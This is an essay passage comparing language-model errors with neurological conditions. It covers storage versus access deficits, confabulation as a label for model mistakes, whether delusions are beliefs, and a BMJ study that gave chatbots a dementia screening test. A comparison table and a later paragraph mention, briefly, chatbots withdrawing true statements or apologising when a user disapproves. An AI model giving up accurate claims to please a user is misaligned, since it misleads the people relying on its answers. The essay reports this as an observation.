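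Suppose a patient can't name 20 of 100 pictures and, a week later, again can't name 20 of the same 100. If the failures occurred at random, the patient would miss only about four pictures both times, because 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 is 4. If the patient had lost knowledge of particular things, nearly all 20 missed pictures should be the same both times.

Researchers still use these criteria. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a test in which someone who can't name a picture of an ostrich hears the first two sounds of the word. The test also checks whether the same person fails to match the word to its picture. *Semantic dementia* reports that a first letter or syllable may help someone with Alzheimer's disease find a word but won't help someone with semantic dementia.

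Later critics thought the distinction useful in principle but found the evidence for it unconvincing. They also argued that nobody can apply the criteria without a theory of how the mind stores knowledge. For example, a partly destroyed memory might still produce the right answer on some days, which would look like an access deficit. An intact memory that was permanently inaccessible would look like a storage deficit.

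Patients can also have both storage and access disorders. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on certain items in both naming and matching, as expected with a storage deficit. They also named far fewer pictures of things they did know when the pictures appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, and this drop was larger than in a group with Alzheimer's disease.

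By these criteria, a model that says pigs have wings in 2 conversations out of 100 has no storage deficit. A patient who had lost the fact should keep getting it wrong, but the model's chance of making the mistake twice in a row is only 4 in 10,000 (0.02 × 0.02). If random sampling causes both errors, an access deficit isn't a good description either, because greedy decoding would remove them without improving the network's access to the fact.

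A model that always errs on a certain wording is harder to classify. BERT treated "squirrels" as mammals but "a squirrel" as a bird. It would repeat this mistake every time it was given the singular, which suggests a storage deficit, but switching to the plural corrects it, which suggests an access deficit. The two criteria agree if we measure consistency across different wordings of the same fact rather than across repetitions of one sentence. BERT is then inconsistent about squirrels, and both criteria indicate an access deficit.

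Counting by fact seems reasonable because patients with semantic dementia tend to fail on the same thing whether they see it, hear its name or have to draw it. Applied to BERT, it assumes that both answers depend on one stored fact about squirrels, but BERT may have learned a separate pattern for each form of the noun and had no single fact to retrieve. The critics' complaint therefore applies to models too, although researchers can examine a network to see which explanation is right.

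The paraphrase test that Kim and colleagues use is a version of the criterion about hints. A hint is useful only if it doesn't give the answer away, so they calculated how much each paraphrase changed the probability of the right answer:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

Here A is the right answer, Q is the original question and V is a paraphrase of it. A large positive ΔI would mean that the paraphrase had supplied part of the answer. The values centered near zero, both for questions that the model got right with some paraphrase and for questions that it got wrong with every paraphrase.

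A fact that seems lost may turn up in later tests. Kim and colleagues point out that trying more paraphrases can only increase the number of facts a model can reach, so their count of unreachable facts is an upper limit. The count also covers only what a model can be prompted to output, and a probe can sometimes find a right answer that the model never outputs.

### False memories and what to call a model's errors

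The neurologist Armin Schnider described a confabulating woman in the hospital who was convinced that she had to go home and feed her baby, though her child had grown up long before. Some patients confabulate spontaneously and act on what they say, as she tried to. Others confabulate only when asked a question they can't answer, which doctors call provoked confabulation.

Most confabulations are about the patient's own life, so "pigs have wings" would be an unusual one. A patient might say it when trying to answer a doctor who asked what pigs use their wings for.

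Many researchers call a model's confident errors hallucinations, but *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) objects that the word suggests a model perceives things. *Confabulation* (2024) collects reasons for using its title word instead: that word doesn't imply sensory experience, carries less stigma for people with mental illness, and makes clear that nobody intended to deceive. Opponents reply that "confabulation" still describes a program as though it were a person.

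*Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) draws a closer parallel with provoked confabulation. Its prompts tell a model to use a section that doesn't exist, and the model attempts the task anyway. The paper suggests that models "may honestly believe" the section exists. But a model could attempt the task without believing this, just as a student might carry on with an exam without pointing out that a page was missing.

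Kim and colleagues define confabulations as confident errors that no rewording of the question corrects. These accounted for 36% of the questions that models got wrong. When the researchers told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share with some expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. (A question counted as uncertain if the model admitted uncertainty on at least one version and answered none correctly.) Most of the original 36% therefore look less like sincere false memories than like guesses by someone who thinks they have to answer.

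*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses "confabulation" even more loosely. The study asked people questions they didn't know the answers to and called their responses confabulations. One participant invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals from a retirement account. Unlike a confabulating patient, someone who makes up a tax rate for an experiment presumably knows it is made up.

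"Confabulation" describes the behavior well in some model errors, such as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. It fits errors caused by sampling or wording less well, because the model isn't filling a gap. The bigger problem is that doctors use the word for sincere statements, and only something with beliefs can be sincere. Applying the word to models in its full clinical sense therefore assumes that they have beliefs.

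### Whether delusions are beliefs

Psychiatrists usually define delusions as beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. People with the Capgras delusion, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. A delusion about pigs would probably be more elaborate than the claim that they have wings. The patient might say that farmers remove the wings at night to keep them secret.

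Some philosophers doubt that delusions are beliefs, partly because patients often fail to act on them. Many people with the Capgras delusion, who say that an impostor has replaced a relative, never search for the real one. In the early 20th century, the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who claimed to be generals never tried to act like generals. Other patients eat their food even though they say the nurses are poisoning it.

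Gregory Currie argues that deluded people mistake something they imagine for something they believe. On this view, a man with a delusion about pigs imagines that they have wings without realizing that he is only imagining it. He has a false belief about his own mind, but not about pigs. This would explain why he might still build his pigpens in the usual way.

Lisa Bortolotti defends the more common view that delusions are beliefs. She accepts that they often clash with a person's other beliefs, resist evidence and fail to guide action, but points out that ordinary beliefs have the same failings, including healthy people's superstitions, prejudices and flattering opinions of themselves. If these failings meant that delusions weren't beliefs, much of what healthy people believe wouldn't count as belief either. Many patients do act on their delusions, and some with the Capgras delusion have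 attacked the supposed impostor. When patients don't act, the illness may have weakened their motivation.

Bortolotti's reply works well for delusions that sometimes guide action. It is less convincing if a claim affects only what the patient says, because there is then little reason to call the claim a belief rather than a habit of speech.

Her argument removes an objection to saying that models have beliefs. If people can believe things they contradict and ignore, a model's inconsistency doesn't prove that it believes nothing. But the argument provides no evidence that models do have beliefs. A deluded person clearly has thousands of ordinary beliefs, such as that food is on the table and that nurses work in hospitals, whereas it is in dispute whether a model has any.

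Currie's account implies that people can be wrong when they say they believe something. Similarly, a chatbot playing the farmer may say that it believes pigs have wings, and a user shouldn't treat this as a report of what the network represents. The comparison is loose, though, because a deluded person can't stop at will, whereas a chatbot will usually drop a role when the user asks.

Failure to act on a claim may be stronger evidence that a model doesn't believe it than that a patient doesn't, because depression or exhaustion could explain the patient's inaction. Suppose a model says that pigs have wings and then designs a pigpen with no room for wings. It may have failed to apply the claim to the task, so a fair test would include several tasks and mention wings in some of them.

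### How the errors compare

| | Person with a disorder | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Disease or injury changes a brain that used to work differently | Missing or false text, random sampling, misleading wording or an assigned role, with no damage needed |
| Stability | Lost knowledge stays lost, wrong words vary, and delusions can last for years | Sampling errors may vanish on the next try, while wording errors return with the wording |
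| Insight | Usually poor in confabulation and delusion | A model may withdraw the error when challenged, but may also withdraw something true |
| Correction | A hint can help with an access deficit, but argument rarely ends a delusion | New text can correct the model for one conversation, and further training can do so for longer |
| Effect on action | Ranges from none to leaving the hospital to feed a baby | None in many chats, but an agent may build a whole plan on the error |

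The difference in cause affects what we can infer. If a retired pig farmer says that pigs have wings, we can be sure that he once knew better, so his doctor can ask what has changed. An ordinary model has no earlier, unimpaired state to compare it with. But when researchers edit or fine-tune a model, they can ask the original the same questions. GPT-4.1 before and after training on insecure code is therefore more like a patient before and after an injury than a newly released model is.

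Insight is hard to compare between patients and chatbots, because a chatbot that apologizes for saying that pigs have wings may only be responding to the user's disapproval.

How easily an error can be corrected depends partly on its type, in models as in patients. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that use uncertainty to find a model's mistakes. Of the errors they flagged, the methods corrected about 30% when some paraphrase could produce the right answer, but only about 4% when none could. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the second kind. Similarly, a person with semantic dementia might need to relearn a fact, while someone with an access deficit needs only a hint. With a chatbot, as with a confabulating patient who has severe amnesia, someone may have to repeat the same correction the next day.

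### Chatbots and a dementia test

*Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024) reported how five chatbots did on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. The maximum score is 30, and 26 or more counts as normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, Gemini 1.5 scored 22 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The paper concluded that nearly all of the chatbots showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots did worse, as older patients do.

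The scores for each part of the test don't support a comparison with semantic dementia. All five chatbots named the animals in the pictures correctly and got full marks for saying what pairs of things had in common. They lost points mainly on visual tasks, such as drawing a clock that showed ten past eleven.

Four of the five also lost two points for not saying where they were. Claude replied that the place and city would depend on the user's location. With those two points, Claude and ChatGPT 4 would have scored 27 and passed. When chatbots said they were not physical beings, the paper called this confabulation, on the grounds that they run on servers in real buildings.

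Gemini 1.5 recalled none of five words it had seen earlier, but got four of them when given hints. In a patient, this would suggest an access deficit. But the words were presumably still in the text the model was processing, so it didn't have to remember them as a patient would.

The paper appeared in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which is known for lighthearted research, and it describes its medical terms as metaphors. Its conclusions still sounded serious to many readers. BMJ Group's press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, did not mention the joke. Language Log's *Age against the machine* pointed out that several news outlets had reported the study without irony. A commenter there objected that impairment is a condition, while decline is a process. Gemini 1.0 did worse than its successor because it was a weaker model from the start, not because it had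 deteriorated.

Other replies appear in Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. Aya Awwad of Mass General Hospital asked why anyone would test text-based systems on spatial tasks that have little to do with their likely uses in medicine. Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou pointed out that a claim of decline would require testing the same model more than once. Dayan answered that people had taken the framing too literally, but that the study was seriously meant to show how human thinking differs from what models do and to question claims that models could replace doctors.

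A low score doesn't always mean impairment in people either. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* reports results on the same test for cognitively healthy people from ethnic minorities in the UK. Only 52.5% scored in the normal range, compared with 96.5% and 98% on two other screening tests. People with less education or weaker English were less likely to pass. If the threshold can misclassify healthy people, it is even weaker evidence of impairment in a chatbot.

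Medical papers have since cited the result as an ordinary finding. *DiAbot*, a paper about a chatbot that screens people for dementia, cites it as showing that leading models perform inconsistently on the test. More recent work adapts the tests instead of applying human cut-offs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses three neuropsychological tests, including pattern puzzles and a spatial memory task, to measure separate abilities. It acknowledges that the model versions aren't fully equivalent to the human ones, because a model can reread earlier steps that a person would have to remember.
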